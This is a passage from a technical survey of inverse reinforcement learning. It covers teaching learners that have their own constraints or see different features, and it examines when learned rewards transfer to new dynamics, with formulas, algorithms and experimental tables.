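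This learner recovers no reward function. It has only a target and a measure of distance from it. If someone removed the obstacle near the stars after the lesson, a learner that had seen (0, 6) would keep collecting pluses.

### The reward in the soft version

With finite prices, an exception to a limit is something the learner can buy. Tschiatschek and colleagues solve this version with Lagrange multipliers, as in ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, and the learner again follows a softmax policy for a reward. That reward is

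$$R(s) = \sum_i (\alpha_i^{+} - \alpha_i^{-})\,\phi_{r,i}(s) - \sum_j \beta_j\,\phi_{c,j}(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i^{\pm} \le C_r, \quad 0 \le \beta_j \le C_c$$

During learning, α⁺ rises while the learner collects less of a feature than the teacher did, α⁻ rises while it collects more, and β rises while the learner exceeds one of its own limits. After each update, the algorithm caps α⁺ and α⁻ at C_r and β at C_c. If a mismatch remains at the end, the corresponding multiplier therefore equals C_r, and if the learner still exceeds a limit, β equals C_c.

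The route problem gives an example of such a reward. The two road markers remain reward features, the car's dislike of the back road becomes a preference feature, and the allowances are zero.

| Driver shows | C_r | C_c | Back-road weight | Slow-lane weight | Weight of the dislike | Car's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 5 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −10 | Fast lane, 99.96% of trips |
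| Back road | 10 | 5 | 10 | −10 | −5 | Back road, 99.98% of trips |
| Slow lane | 5 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −10 | Slow lane, 99.98% of trips |

The driver's true weights are 0.5 and 0.4, but every number in the table is plus or minus one of the two mismatch penalties, because the car matches no feature exactly and every multiplier therefore reaches its cap. The sign shows the direction of the mismatch. In the first row, the car ends up in the fast lane, as the closest imitator did.

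Teaching succeeds in the third row, but the learned reward misrepresents the driver's preferences. A step on the back road scores −5 − 10 = −15, although it is the road he likes best. If the car's owner later lifted the motorway rule and deleted the −10, the car would still prefer the slow lane, which would score 5, to the back road, which would score −5. Teaching that takes the learner's limits into account produces good behaviour under those limits, but not a reward that the learner could use without them.

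When the learner can comfortably match the demonstrations within its limits, the multipliers stay below their caps and are ordinary maximum causal entropy weights, with the usual ambiguities. The further the learner's limits force it to depart from the teacher, the more its reward reflects its own penalty weights.

### Which limits the learner keeps

Every limit in this model, including the hard ones, applies to an expected discounted total. Hard limits are hard only in that the learner cannot exceed them by accepting a penalty. In one illustration, the learner accepts being within one cell of a green "distractor" at most 10% of the time. In the experiments with hard limits, the allowance is 2.5 for each preference feature, with γ = 0.99. A learner that stood beside a distractor forever would collect a total of 100. A policy that does this on one run in forty therefore stays within the limit,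 as does one that spends two early steps there on every run, though an allowance of zero would exclude both.

The soft version does not guarantee that even the average stays within the limit. In the second row of the table, the allowance for the back road is zero, but the car takes that road on almost every trip because it values copying the teacher more than it dislikes the road. A designer who needs the limit to hold has to use the hard version with a zero allowance. The learner must also know the transition probabilities, because it uses them to compute its expected totals.

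### Choosing demonstrations when the teacher knows the limits

A teacher who knows the learner's hard limits can treat them as its own. The algorithm AWARE-CMDP finds the policy with the highest true return among those whose totals lie in the permitted set Ω, and demonstrates that policy. If the teacher can convey feature expectations exactly, the gain over showing the unrestricted optimum π\* is

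$$\max_{\mu \in \Omega} w^* \cdot \mu \;-\; w^* \cdot \mathrm{Proj}_{\Omega}\big(\mu_r(\pi^*)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

This difference cannot be negative, because the first term is a maximum over a set of points that includes the projection. In the example, the difference is 5.4 − 1.0 = 4.4.

When the limits are linear, the teacher can solve the problem exactly as a linear program. The unknowns are z(s, a), the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair, scaled to add up to 1 (the allowances scale with them):

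$$\max_{z \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\, w^* \cdot \phi_r(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\,\phi_c(s) \le \bar\delta_c$$

$$\sum_a z(s',a) = (1-\gamma)P_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, z(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'$$

The last line keeps the frequencies consistent with the starting distribution P₀ and the dynamics T. Dividing z(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a in that state. For the car that may use the back road on one trip in five, the solution is to use it that often and take the slow lane otherwise, for a return of 0.718.

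Soft limits are harder because the teacher has to anticipate how the learner will weigh them against its other goals, which nests the learner's optimisation inside the teacher's. AWARE-BIL replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions and searches over the multipliers directly. Under these conditions, either the learner keeps its limits and β can lie anywhere up to C_c, or it exceeds them and β equals C_c. The algorithm solves each case and keeps the better result. Both cases are non-convex, so a gradient method can stop at a policy that is only locally best. Tschiatschek and colleagues start the search from two points to reduce that risk, but they prove no guarantee for AWARE-BIL.

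### Discovering the limits by teaching

If the teacher does not know the learner's limits and gets no feedback, it can generally do no better than ignore them. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore have the teacher and learner interact in rounds. The teacher shows feature totals, the learner responds with the closest totals its limits allow, and the teacher uses that response to choose the next demonstration.

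In ADAWARE-VOL, the teacher keeps an outer estimate of the learner's permitted set. Suppose the teacher shows μ_T and the learner answers with μ_L. Because the permitted set is convex and μ_L is its closest point to μ_T, no permitted point can lie beyond μ_L in the direction of μ_T. The teacher removes that region from the estimate and next shows the best policy in what remains. The estimate always contains the true set, so each demonstration is at least as good as the learner's best permitted policy. Once the learner matches a demonstration to within ε, it is therefore within ε of its own optimum. If m linear inequalities define the permitted set and there are d reward features, teaching takes at most on the order of m^d rounds.

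ADAWARE-LIN starts from the learner's last response, μ_L, and moves in the direction of the true reward weights, w\*. It uses binary search to find the largest α for which some policy can achieve μ_L + αw\*, and it keeps no estimate of the set. If α is at least α_min in every round, the learner's return rises each round and comes within 2ε of the best after a number of rounds of order (D²/(ε α_min)) log(D/ε), where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies.

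In the example with stars and pluses, both algorithms reach the optimum on the fourth demonstration:

| Demonstration | ADAWARE-VOL shows | Learner's return | ADAWARE-LIN shows | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 1.0 | (10, 0) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 9) | 5.4 | (5.74, 4.26) | 3.48 |
| 3 | (1, 5.67) | 5.04 | (3.69, 6.31) | 5.18 |
| 4 | (0, 6) | 5.4 | (2.29, 7.71) | 5.4 |

The return under ADAWARE-VOL dips in the third round because the estimate still includes a corner that the learner cannot reach. ADAWARE-VOL's guarantee covers only the final policy. With ε = 0.1 and α_min = 1, the bound for ADAWARE-LIN is on the order of 10,000 rounds in this example, so it is little guide to speed in practice.

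Both guarantees assume that the teacher observes the learner's exact totals and that the learner chooses the closest point in Euclidean distance. If the learner weighted some mismatches more heavily than others, ADAWARE-VOL could rule out policies that the learner would accept.

### Results in the grid world

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested AWARE-BIL on 10 × 10 grids with two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2 each. Every time the learner collects an object, there is a 10% chance that the run ends. Green distractors stand near the stars and yellow ones near the pluses. Learner L1 has no preferences, L2 avoids being within one cell of a green distractor, and L3 to L5 add more and more conditions until L5 avoids everything within two cells of either colour. With C_r = 5 and C_c = 10, the average rewards over ten random worlds were:

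| Teacher | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the learner's preferences | 7.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Takes them into account (AWARE-BIL) | 8.00 | 7.20 | 4.86 | 3.15 | 1.30 |

With the unaware teacher, a single dislike of something near the stars reduces the reward from 8 to almost nothing. This teacher collects only stars, so each plus L2 picks up counts as a mismatch, and L2 best meets its own objective by collecting almost nothing. With the aware teacher, L2 earns 7.20, which is nine tenths of 8.00 and equals what it would earn by collecting pluses as fast as L1 collects stars. Collecting dots at that rate would earn 1.60, and L5, which avoids both of the better objects, earns 1.30. Much of the decline from L2 to L5 is probably due to these learners' own preferences, which limit what they collect. Some of it may come from AWARE-BIL stopping at a local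 optimum, but the scores don't show how much each contributes.

Changing the penalty weights can lead learners to violate their soft limits. With C_r = 10 and C_c = 5, L2 earns 8.14 even with the unaware teacher, while L3 stays at 0.01. With C_r = 10 and C_c = 1, L5 earns 8.49 with the unaware teacher and 8.46 with the aware one. Tschiatschek and colleagues explain that such a learner values the reward more than its preferences. A high score can therefore mean that the teacher accommodated the learner's preferences or that the learner acted against them, and average reward alone does not distinguish the two.

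For unknown limits, the experimenters used the hard version and compared the two adaptive algorithms with AWARE-CMDP, the unaware teacher, and a cautious teacher that assumes every learner has all of L5's dislikes. Within a few rounds, both adaptive algorithms came close to AWARE-CMDP and clearly outperformed the other two teachers. ADAWARE-VOL's performance fell slightly in later rounds, which the experimenters attributed to approximations in computing the learner's projection.

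The NeurIPS reviewers of Tschiatschek and colleagues' paper liked the problem but doubted how widely the solutions would apply. One objected that the methods need linear rewards and that a small grid is very different from self-driving cars and surgical training. Another doubted that the approach would scale, noted that the main test with unknown limits used only two preference features, and asked what a learner could do alone with a fixed set of demonstrations. The paper lists that question as future work. The third reviewer remarked that a teacher with more information should obviously do better, which made the results sound trivial.

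That last objection applies more to AWARE-CMDP than to the adaptive algorithms, which have to gather their information themselves. A more practical difficulty is that all four algorithms need the true reward weights as a list of numbers. A machine teacher with that list could often just send it to a machine learner. The algorithms make the most sense when the teacher can communicate only through demonstrations, for instance when the learner is a person.

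### Learners that perceive different features

So far the teacher and learner have described the world with the same reward features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, drop that assumption. The teacher has a feature vector φ(s), but the learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case A leaves some features out, as when a car's sensors miss something that a human driver sees.

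Their first example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. To the learner, this looks the same as going to the left-hand end and alternating there, which averages −0.75. Here, too, a suboptimal demonstration is better for the learner. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it averages only 0.25, but the learner's worst misreading then averages no less than −0.25.

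Haug and colleagues measure the danger with the teaching risk:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v$$

The directions v with Av = 0 are the differences that the learner cannot perceive, and the risk is the length of the part of w\* (scaled to length 1) that lies among them. If the learner matches the teacher to within ε as far as it can see, the gap in true return is less than

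$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w^*) \cdot \mathrm{diam}$$

where diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a direction orthogonal to the invisible ones. More demonstrations can shrink the first term but not the second.

The teacher can lower the risk by teaching the learner new features, either by pointing them out to a person or by adding a sensor to a machine. In the five-cell example, the risk starts at its maximum of 1 because the middle cell has no reward and the learner can't see anything that affects the reward. Adding a feature for the right-hand cell lowers the risk to 0.77, and then adding one for the left-hand cell lowers it to 0.45. The algorithm TRGREEDY adds whichever available feature reduces the risk most, and then provides demonstrations.

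In grid worlds with a few rewarding cells and a few obstacles, the method usually began with a feature marking one of those cells. Over 100 larger random grids, it clearly beat adding features at random. It performed almost as well as a method that simulates the learner for every candidate feature, which is much slower and requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm. Learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic.

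In the route problem, a car that perceives only the back-road marker has a risk of 0.62. With the fuel-economy feature (1 on the back road, 0.8 in the slow lane), the risk is zero because that feature is proportional to the true reward. Haug and colleagues assume that such features are unavailable, since supplying one amounts to stating the reward.

A car that perceives both road markers also has a risk of zero, but the motorway rule still sends it to the fast lane. The bound assumes that the learner can match what it sees, and the guarantees for learners with limits assume that the learner and teacher share features. Neither result covers a learner that can't match what it sees and also doesn't share the teacher's features.

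### Teachers with less information

Later work on teaching IRL learners mostly reduces what the teacher has to know. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021), the teacher needs the learner's current policy but not its update rule. It picks the demonstration with the lowest ratio of likelihood under the learner's policy to likelihood under the teacher's own. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) let the teacher see only one learner trajectory per round. The teacher chooses where that trajectory starts, runs IRL on it to estimate the learner's current reward, and then selects a demonstration by the same ratio. They tested this in a simulated driving task. This feedback is much more realistic than the exact totals that ADAWARE-VOL uses, but Zayanov and colleagues assume that the learner acts on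 a reward in the shared features, and they include no separate limits of its own.

A teacher with several learners faces a further obstacle, because the learners may need different demonstrations. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, consider two learners that are alike except that one action often fails for the second. If it fails often enough, that learner does better to aim for a smaller reward. They prove that two learners need different demonstrations whenever the same reward leads to different optimal policies for them. No single set of trips could therefore teach both a car that may use the back road and one that may not.

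Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, group the studies by Haug and by Tschiatschek with work that uses one environment and mainly demonstrations. Their teacher first selects environments that reveal different information about the reward, then the feedback to give in each. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most with five queries of a single type, but comparisons between trajectories narrowed them most with unlimited data. The method is designed to teach one reward that works across environments, whereas AWARE-BIL is designed to produce good behaviour in one learner.

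The learner can also report what it has understood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies teachers who choose pairs of trajectories and say which is better. In simulation, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner's beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns, each one's knowledge went out of date and the advantage shrank. The learner then sent statements chosen to correct what the current teacher believed about it, which recovered part of the loss. In a study with 101 people, these statements improved the learner's final agreement with the true reward. In the rounds that participants taught themselves, regret fell more with these statements than with none, but not more than with a plain summary of the learner's beliefs. The statements concern what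 the learner knows about the reward. A learner could presumably report its limits in a similar way, which would spare the teacher the search that ADAWARE-VOL carries out.

### Changing the teacher or the demonstrations

In robotics, the teacher is often a program that engineers train in simulation with information the real robot will lack. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses a corridor with a goal at one end to show why this teacher is hard to copy. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. A student that can see only a few cells ahead learns the average of the teacher's actions, so it steps left or right at random until it gets near an end. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable". Both papers study direct imitation rather than reward inference. Engineers can also retrain this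 kind of teacher, which passengers cannot do with a human driver.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the student's predicted actions differ from the teacher's. In one test, a maze contains lava that the student cannot tell from the path. The teacher trained with the penalty walks around the maze, and the student takes the same route to the goal in every test run. On a simulated quadrotor avoiding obstacles by camera, the student's success rate was 46%, compared with 38% without the penalties and 5% for plain imitation. The unmodified teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, so most of the gap between student and teacher remained.

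Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the teacher's inputs instead. They train two encoders, one for each agent's observations, to give the same output whenever the two agents are in the same situation. The teacher then learns its policy from that shared output alone. Its rewards do not influence the encoders, which keeps its private information out of the shared output. In a task where only the teacher knows which of four corners holds the goal, the student succeeded every time, compared with 37% for Messikommer and colleagues' method and 24% for plain imitation. Success fell to 28% when the rewards could influence the encoders. The method needs paired observations from both agents, and Mammadov and colleagues do not prove that the student can reproduce the policy. *RAIL* addresses limits on what a learner can perceive, and a learner that refuses certain actions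 would need a different method.

Human teachers can also adjust when told what the robot cannot do. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) used models of the robot's dynamics to judge whether each demonstrated movement was feasible for the robot, and showed the result to the demonstrator. Four people tried this on a task that involved inserting a pipette into a vial. Their follow-up, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), had 15 participants and two tasks, and reports imitation performance more than 3.2 times as good with the feedback as without it. The participants used their own judgment to make roughly the adjustment that AWARE-CMDP computes with linear programming, and nobody had to write down a reward.

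Both versions also give less weight to infeasible movements during learning. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) does this without a prior model of the robot. Its method trains a network to reconstruct movements the robot has made, and treats a demonstrated movement as infeasible if the network reconstructs it badly. This learner-side remedy suits demonstrations that are mostly feasible but include a few movements that are too fast. For the motorway car, it would give less weight to every trip the driver made on the back road, and those trips are the only evidence that he wanted to save fuel.

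## Using a learned reward under different dynamics, bodies or tasks

The motorway car and its driver share one road network, so a given turn takes both to the same place. For a learner in another city or with a different body, the same action may have a different result, and a reward that perfectly explains the teacher's behaviour may lead the learner to behave wrongly.

A teacher at a junction has two actions: L leads to X, which is worth 1, and R leads to Y, which is worth 0. Either way the trip ends one step later. The teacher takes L. A reward of 1 for reaching X explains this choice, and so does a reward of 1 for taking L. If the junction then changes so that L leads to Y and R leads to X, a learner rewarded for reaching X takes R and gets there, but one rewarded for taking L still takes L and ends up at Y, even if Y is a hazard.

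Even with a noisy teacher, we can't distinguish the two rewards from choices at this junction, however much data we collect, because the rewards differ only by potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, the reward at X arrives one step later and counts for 0.9 at the junction, so a reward of 0.9 for L produces exactly the same mix of L and R.

### What a reward needs to survive new dynamics

Write e(s, a) for the learned reward minus the true one. Under dynamics T, this error leaves a noisy learner's policy unchanged exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

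$$e(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Because T appears on the right side of the equation, an error that is harmless at the old junction can be harmful at the rebuilt one. A constant error c is harmless under any dynamics, since v = c/(1 − γ) solves the equation for every T. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that exact transfer requires knowing the reward up to a constant, even if the designer only wants to cover all small variations on one set of dynamics.

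### Demonstrations from more than one environment

At the rebuilt junction the teacher takes R, which a reward for L cannot explain. Watching the teacher in both places therefore rules that reward out, and Rolland and colleagues turn the idea into a general test. They assume noisy teachers with the same reward and noise level λ, whose policies the learner knows exactly. For each environment i, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward in terms of the teacher's policy and an unknown value function v_i. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions must be equal. With n states and k actions, that gives nk linear equations for 2n unknowns. A constant in the reward always goes undetected, so the equations can fix at most 2n − 1 of the unknowns. The reward is known up to a constant if and only if they fix that many:

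$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

Each subscripted T is the n × n matrix of transition probabilities for one action in one environment, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. This means that the only error that amounts to shaping in both environments must be a constant.

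The two junctions fail this test. With four states (the junction, X, Y and the end of the trip), they need a rank of 7 but have only 5. The teacher's choices show that X is worth 1 more than Y, but they leave three constants free: one at the junction, one shared by X and Y, and one at the end. If the learner subtracts 2 from both X and Y, the reward still fits everything the teacher did. At a third junction, where L skips straight to the end and R leads to X, that learner would take L and miss X. With demonstrations at this third junction, and at a fourth where one action leads back to the start, the three constants could no longer vary independently.

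Many learners need less than this. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank test for whether demonstrations in a single named target would add any information about the reward. By this test, demonstrations at any other junction whose actions lead to X or Y would add nothing to those from the two junctions.

Randomly generated dynamics with 18 states and five actions passed the full test in all 100 trials, but environments with more structure may never pass. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of teachers is enough when the environment has an exogenous variable, one that evolves regardless of what the agent does. For example, a teacher that cannot influence the wind never reveals whether it prefers windy conditions. This gap does not affect the learner's optimal policy if the learner cannot influence the wind either. In a windy grid world, a reward learned from demonstrations under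 four wind distributions gave the optimal policy under new winds, although the reward remained undetermined. In a model of corporate investment with random productivity shocks, the rank was 552 instead of the necessary 799. When the reward was written as a weighted sum of three known features, the method recovered the weights exactly.

### How different the environments have to be

The rank test assumes that the learner knows the teachers' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learner with only a finite set of demonstrations can infer the opposite of the true reward, even when the two environments pass the test.

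Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The teacher has almost no influence in either environment, so it acts almost at random. A reward with the sign reversed explains this behavior nearly as well as the true reward does. The rank condition still holds for every β above zero. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, a learner with the reversed reward prefers to leave.

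They therefore measure how different the environments are by using principal angles between subspaces. For given dynamics, the errors that amount to shaping form an n-dimensional subspace of the space of all rewards. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and in the example it shrinks with β.

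If each of two teachers is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the learner's loss under any dynamics whatever is at most

$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and σ depend on the environment and the form of the noise. The reasoning is geometric. Each teacher confines the learned reward to a narrow band around a line through the true one, and two bands that cross at a small angle overlap in a long, thin diamond. The far tips of the diamond are rewards that fit both teachers and are still badly wrong. Reducing θ₂ from 90° to 10° makes the bound about 66 times larger.

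With one teacher, the corresponding bound is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\epsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}$$

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the teacher's dynamics and the learner's, and D is the greatest distance between two permitted rewards. More demonstrations reduce only ε̂. A reward from a single environment therefore comes with a guarantee only for dynamics close to the original.

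These bounds are useful for comparing environments but not for predicting losses. With the usual entropy, the two-teacher bound contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward. For R = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million, and it grows as the teacher becomes less noisy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the bounds as worst cases. They tested the trend in a grid world where one teacher faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the learned reward then transferred better to two new settings: a grid with a south wind, and a windless grid with its actions cyclically shifted, which is much like the rebuilt junction.

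### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If the environment is easy to reconfigure but the teacher's time is scarce, the learner can choose the dynamics in which it asks for demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such method with guarantees on the number of demonstrations needed.

For each available set of dynamics P, they compute an information matrix M_P, which measures how strongly the teacher's policy would respond to a change in each direction of the reward. If M_k is the total information after k rounds, the gain from asking under P is

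$$g_k(P) = \big\| M_k^{\dagger/2}\, M_P\, M_k^{\dagger/2} \big\|_2$$

where † marks a pseudo-inverse. The gain is large when P would reveal something that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It also multiplies the bound on the learner's loss under P, so the dynamics with the most to teach are those where the current reward may fail worst. The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the algorithm first asks under each set of dynamics in turn. Once its estimate is good enough, it always asks where the estimated gain is largest.

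After this warm-up, the upper bound on the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics are available. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that cannot be inferred from any of the available dynamics, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that term.

In the main experiment, each learner had 100 demonstrations and ten randomly generated sets of dynamics, with 20 states and five actions. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. Rewards transfer about equally badly between every pair of dynamics in the "evenly diverse" sets, while some pairs are much closer than others in the "unevenly diverse" sets.

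| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Copied policy, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The last two rows count against the usual argument for IRL. With demonstrations from a single environment, the learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy. More varied demonstrations improved the reward's transfer, and choosing them well helped mainly when the available dynamics were unevenly spread.

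In a second test with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The guarantees cover only the version with a warm-up, which used a third of its budget on that stage and caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often picked unsolvable mazes. A noisy teacher who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. Villin and colleagues simulated teachers that fit the noise model exactly, and their method has not yet been tested with human teachers or in large environments.

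### State-only rewards from one environment

A designer with demonstrations from only one environment has to replace the missing evidence with an assumption. The best-known one is that the reward depends on the state alone, which excludes a reward for L at once. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a widely used method on it. A classifier learns to tell the teacher's transitions from the learner's, while the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable. The classifier's estimate that a transition came from the teacher has the form

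$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb any shaping. The test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards, after two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. Training on the learned reward produced a new crawling gait that scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8.

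Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out when g really is the reward. If training reaches its exact equilibrium, D is ½ everywhere, so f equals log π_E, the logarithm of the teacher's action probability. With deterministic dynamics and a state-only reward, this means

$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,V(s') - V(s)$$

for every transition from s to s′, where V is the teacher's value function. States that can follow the same state must then have the same error in h. If such links connect all the states, as Cao and colleagues also require, and each state can follow some state, g is the true reward up to a constant.

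At the original junction, X and Y are linked because both can follow it. Nothing links them to the end of the trip, and no action leads back to the junction. The state-only assumption therefore leaves the same three constants free as demonstrations at both junctions do.

The other conditions also matter. If the reward can depend on actions, all the shaping ambiguity returns, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards in economics usually depend on them. When transitions are random, f varies with the next state but log π_E does not, so the two may never match. Kang shows that replacing h(s′) with its average fixes the mismatch, but that the reward is still undetermined unless the actions' effects are varied enough.

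*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes environments that satisfy the linking condition as Fu and colleagues stated it but in which the reward still cannot be recovered. It suggests requiring instead that P̄ − I have rank n − 1, where P̄ is the transition matrix averaged over the teacher's actions. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large random environments almost always meet this requirement, and they attribute failed transfers to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

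The rank requirement is not sufficient, because the averaging removes the comparison between actions, which is all we can learn from demonstrations. For example, in the two-state environment where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, P̄ − I has the required rank of 1, but the teacher acts at random whatever the states are worth. A better training algorithm may well improve transfer elsewhere, but it could not recover a reward from those demonstrations.

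### Anchored rewards and data from the target

Econometricians instead assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. This assumption allows random transitions and rewards that depend on actions. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a known cost. Kang proves that the anchor's reward, the teacher's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine every other reward.

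He calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because for any noisy teacher, some reward with the chosen anchor fits the teacher's behaviour. That is true in the source environment, but a false anchor can make transfer fail. Suppose the designer assumes that R has a reward of 0 in every state, when both actions at X actually have a reward of 1. The only reward that fits both the anchor and the teacher gives 0.9 for L at the junction and 0 for both actions at X, so it fails at the rebuilt junction.

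In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) take the anchor as given and ask how best to use it when the learner has demonstrations from the source and reward-free transitions from the target. They solve the source and target equations together, because estimating the reward first and then planning with it would carry any mismatch left in the source equations into the target. They set this up as a minimax problem in which one set of functions represents candidate values and another is used to detect violations of the equations.

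Write b₁(q₁) for the mismatch in the source equations at an estimate q₁, and b₂(q₁, q₂) for the mismatch in the target equations. Near the solution, the joint method behaves as if the target equation were

$$b_2(q_1,q_2) + (I-\Pi)(I-\gamma_1 P_1)^{-1}\, b_1(q_1) = 0$$

where P₁ gives the source transitions under the anchor action and Π replaces each action's value with the anchor's. If q₁ is off by δ, then b₂ changes by (I − Π)δ and the added term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two cancel. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain.

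They tested both methods in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The target had altered clinical dynamics, a different discount factor and a different noise level. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Measure in the target, except for the reward | Reward first, then planning | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of state values | 83.38 | 6.74 |
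| Squared error of action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Squared error of the source reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The error in predicted state values fell by 92%, but regret fell by only 2%. An error that raises the value of every treatment in a state by the same amount makes the prediction wrong but doesn't change which treatment is chosen. The simple method was almost as good for choosing treatments, so the joint method is worth its extra complexity mainly when someone needs to know how well patients will do under the new policy.

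### New bodies and new tasks

A different body counts as a change of dynamics when the learner has the same states and commands as the teacher but the commands have different effects. The damaged ant fits this description, as does the ant with legs of twice the normal length that Zhang and colleagues used as another target. Both bodies were simulated, and the ant learned its new gait by practising in the simulator. The pipetting robot of Takahashi and colleagues had a human teacher, whose body was of a different kind from its own, but it learned to imitate feasible movements and did not infer a reward.

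The rank condition, the principal-angle bounds and the guarantees for active choice all require the teacher and learner to have identical states and actions, so they do not apply to a robot arm with more joints than its teacher's. The designer would first have to describe both bodies in common terms, such as the position of the tool. The new body may also reach positions that the teacher never could. The intact ant never crawled on two legs, so its demonstrations do not show that posture.

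Using a learned reward for a new task can require knowing its scale. Rolland and colleagues mention a tax on financial trades, whose effect depends on what investors gain from trading. To predict that effect, an economist would subtract the known cost of the tax from the learned reward, so both must be in the same units. When teachers are noisy, the scale of the learned reward depends on the assumed noise level λ. An economist who assumes twice the true λ will predict only half the true response to a small tax.

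## Learning from imperfect teachers and doing better than they did

An economist who assumes twice the true noise level gets the size of a response wrong but not its direction, whereas a learner that misjudges what kind of mistakes its teacher makes can get the direction wrong too. This error matters most when the learner is supposed to outperform the teacher, because it then has no reason to stay close to what the teacher did.

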